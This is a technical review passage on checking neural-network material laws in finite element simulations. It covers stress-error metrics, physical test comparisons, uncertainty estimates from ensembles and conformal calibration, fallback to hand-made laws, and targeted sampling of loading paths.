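### Why a small training error is not enough

Some networks learn by reducing the imbalance of forces in a body, without any stress data. Dean and Bahtiri (2026) argue in *PI-GINOT* that a small training error in such a network does not show that its stresses are accurate. The error depends on where the training points lie and how much weight each type of imbalance receives. It can fall while the stresses remain wrong where there are few points or where stress changes steeply.

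Their own network replaces the solver and predicts how flat tensile specimens of different shapes deform, using a fixed, hand-made material law. They compared its predictions for eight specimens with Abaqus simulations. The errors were between 2.1% and 7.1% for displacements, but between 10.0% and 47.6% for stress components. Cao and Song found a similar gap. The largest stress errors occurred in specimens with a narrow middle section.

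The network's accuracy on one of these specimens depends heavily on the measure used. It predicted the peak stress to within 0.9% and the average axial force almost exactly, but the error across the stress field was 41%, and the force through individual cross-sections was wrong by 10% on average. Dean and Bahtiri consider the network potentially useful for quick comparisons of shapes, but not for predicting where fatigue or fracture begins.

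The argument, but not the numbers, also applies to material laws learned from force imbalance. The cross-section check, however, is of little use for a learned material law in a finite element program. The solver balances the forces whatever the law is, so the force along the specimen would be nearly constant even if the law were badly wrong.

### Comparison with a physical test

Only a physical test can show that the law suits the real material. The specimen should differ from those used for training, and the engineer should compare both its deformation and the force it carries. *Automatic-Differentiation-Enabled Finite Element Model Updating* tested six trained networks on the second perforated sheet, which was not part of any training data. The fully connected network trained on the first sheet had the lowest median error in the second sheet's stretches, but its force error was 8.4%, the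 second highest of the six. Comparing deformation alone would therefore have favoured a network that predicted the force poorly.

A simulation may also differ from measurement for reasons unrelated to the material law. All six networks had their largest stretch errors in the same place, near the edge of one hole. The researchers therefore suspect the finite element mesh, their reconstruction of the boundary conditions or the assumption that the polymer keeps its volume. If they had tested only one network, they might have blamed the material law. Simulating the same specimen with at least one other law, perhaps a hand-made one, helps to separate errors in the material law from other errors.

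### Monitoring a running analysis

The loads on a real structure can produce strains that nobody tested, so some checks have to run during the analysis. The simplest compares each strain component with its training range, but it misses untested combinations of components. If the training tests stretched the sheet by up to 0.001 in one direction at a time, a simultaneous stretch of 0.001 in both directions passes this check, even though the network was never trained on such data. Measuring the distance to the nearest training sample is safer, although for a material with memory the program also has to compare the loading histories.

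Training data can also be too sparse around states inside the training range. In *CANN-EUCLID*, most of the strains in the training plate clustered around stretching in a ratio of two to one, and errors tended to be larger in the sparsely covered regions near the edge of the range. A useful monitor would therefore report how many training samples lie near the current state.

An energy balance for the whole structure compares the work of the external loads with the kinetic energy plus the energy in the material. If the program calculates the material's energy by adding up stress times strain increment, the balance mainly tests the time integration. It doesn't detect a material law that creates energy, because the calculated material energy falls by as much as the kinetic energy rises.

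The program can test the law by checking at each integration point that the total work since an unstressed start never becomes negative. The energy-producing sheet fails this test after one square cycle. The test is much weaker once a material has yielded.

### How well uncertainty estimates flag errors

Other monitors estimate how uncertain each prediction is. *AI Meets Plasticity* distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise and natural variation in the material, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and imperfect models. Epistemic uncertainty matters most for an untested loading path, and more data can often reduce it. A common way to estimate it is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ.

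Some evidence suggests that disagreement between networks rises with error. *A finite-element-inspired bipartite graph learned simulator for manufacturability assessment* (2026) uses three networks that predict how metal sheets deform during forming. Across 25 test simulations for each case study, places where the networks disagreed more tended to have larger errors. The researchers describe this as an empirical indication and do not claim that disagreement gives reliable error limits. The networks also replace the whole simulation, not only the material law.

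*Single- to multi-fidelity history-dependent learning with uncertainty quantification and disentanglement* (2025) uses a Bayesian recurrent network as a material law. The network learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. On an unseen loading path, the band of epistemic uncertainty was narrow but covered all three stress components. It widened as the strain grew and narrowed with more training data, as an uncertainty estimate should. An ordinary recurrent network overfitted one of the stress components. However, a single path gives little evidence of how often the band would miss the correct stress.

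Disagreement between networks can fail to reveal errors outside the training data, where engineers most need a warning. The evidence comes from a neighbouring field. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict the energy of carbon atoms and the forces between them. They produced groups of 100 networks in four ways, for example by resampling the training data or changing the initial weights, and used each group to predict properties outside the training data, such as the energy of crystals under compression or extension. The disagreement within a group often levelled off or even fell as the errors grew.

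The gap between the networks can stay the same while the error keeps growing, perhaps partly because their S-shaped activation function, tanh, levels off. Wollner and colleagues trained five copies of each rubber network. Beyond the training data, the copies of each network agreed with each other, while networks of different designs diverged. Comparing several designs is therefore better than comparing several copies of one. Agreement is still a poor reason to trust a prediction, although strong disagreement is a good reason to distrust it.

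In *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, Bahmani (2026) trains a network to predict a lower and an upper limit for the stress in soft tissues, whose properties vary between individuals. Tests on further specimens then show how far the measured stresses fall outside these limits, and the method widens the limits accordingly. It counts each loading path as one observation because neighbouring points on a path tend to have similar errors, and treating them as independent would make the limits too narrow.

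This calibration guarantees that the limits contain the whole stress path of a new specimen with a chosen probability, provided that the specimen and its loading come from the same population as the calibration tests. With n calibration paths, this probability cannot exceed n/(n + 1). Eight paths, as in one of the examples, therefore allow at most 89%, and 99% would need 99 paths.

In a test on simulated artery tissue, the limits remained useful somewhat beyond the training range but were too narrow at very large strains. Bahmani notes that the method mainly covers natural variation and does not model epistemic uncertainty. Narrow limits outside the training range are therefore not evidence that the law is correct there.

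### Falling back on a conventional law

A program can also act on a warning by switching to a more reliable material law. In *Mixing Data-Driven and Physics-Based Constitutive Models using Uncertainty-Driven Phase Fields*, Storm, Sun and colleagues (2025) test this with a Gaussian process, a statistical interpolation method that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The Gaussian process stands in for a hand-made plasticity law where its uncertainty is low, and the program uses the hand-made law itself where the uncertainty is high. A smooth transition zone blends the stresses of the two.

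When a point switches to the hand-made law, that law needs a plastic strain that the Gaussian process does not calculate. The program therefore stores every point's strain history and runs it through the hand-made law to calculate the plastic strain.

In a simulated tension test, a Gaussian process trained on only ten loading curves missed the yielding of the material, but switching between it and the hand-made law gave results close to those of the hand-made law alone. When the program updated the choice of law only once per load increment, the switch lagged by about one increment, and the result depended on increment size. Allowing up to three updates per increment removed this effect.

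Storm and colleagues also varied the uncertainty threshold at which the program switches to the hand-made law. In a notched plate, a higher threshold meant fewer calls to that law, but it increased the error of the Gaussian process with the least data, and some simulations did not converge. Switching without a transition zone gave almost the same accuracy, but simulations failed more often at high thresholds.

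The method can miss errors during unloading, because this Gaussian process depends only on the current strain. A similar model of the steel bar would predict 200 MPa at a strain of 0.0025, even during unloading, when the correct stress is 100 MPa. Its uncertainty would be low because the strain lies well inside the training data, so the program would not switch. Some points near the notches did unload. The researchers found that this had little effect on their results, but they state that the method does not guarantee a switch in such cases.

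A fallback also requires a law that engineers trust more than the network. If the network replaces a slow simulation of the microstructure, the program can run that simulation at the few points that need it. But for a soil that no hand-made law describes well, there may be no reliable fallback.

### Finite tests and endless loading histories

No set of tests can cover all loading histories. A history of only five steps, with six strain components in each, contains 30 numbers, and testing every combination of ten values for each number would take 10³⁰ tests. A network may therefore pass every check and still fail on a loading path that occurs in the simulation.

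Random tests can only bound how often the law fails. If it passes on 300 paths drawn at random from those the structure will experience, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such paths, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. However, 1% of a model with 100,000 integration points is 1,000 points, and these may lie together where the structure is most heavily loaded.

Targeted sampling searches for strain paths that the network predicts badly, rather than relying on random draws to find them. *Machine Learning-Based Constitutive Modelling for Granular Materials* (Guan, 2023) applies it to networks that learn from simulations of individual grains. The method ranks candidate paths by estimated uncertainty, which doesn't require running the computationally demanding grain simulation. It then simulates only the most uncertain paths, skipping close neighbours of those already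 chosen, and retrains the network with the new data. A network trained this way on single loading cycles also performed quite well on multiple cycles.

The thesis also describes a check-and-revision loop for networks in an explicit solver, where errors accumulated over many steps. Each round extends the training range and improves the network. The loop concentrates the tests on strains that occur in structures. But a faulty law can make the simulated structure follow the wrong strain paths, so the engineer has to repeat the loop until the paths stop changing.

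Targeted sampling relies on uncertainty rising with error. Guan found this relation for granular materials, but the results for carbon show that it can fail outside the training data. The search also covers only the candidate paths it is given. Clay below an excavation floor, for example, is squeezed from the side while its vertical load falls. If no candidate path includes this loading, ranking the candidates will not find the error there.

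The engineer does not need to sample for properties that the network's structure guarantees. For a network that outputs a single energy, a few elastic cycles are enough to check for coding mistakes, so the engineer can use most of the tests for stiffness and strength, which no architecture guarantees.
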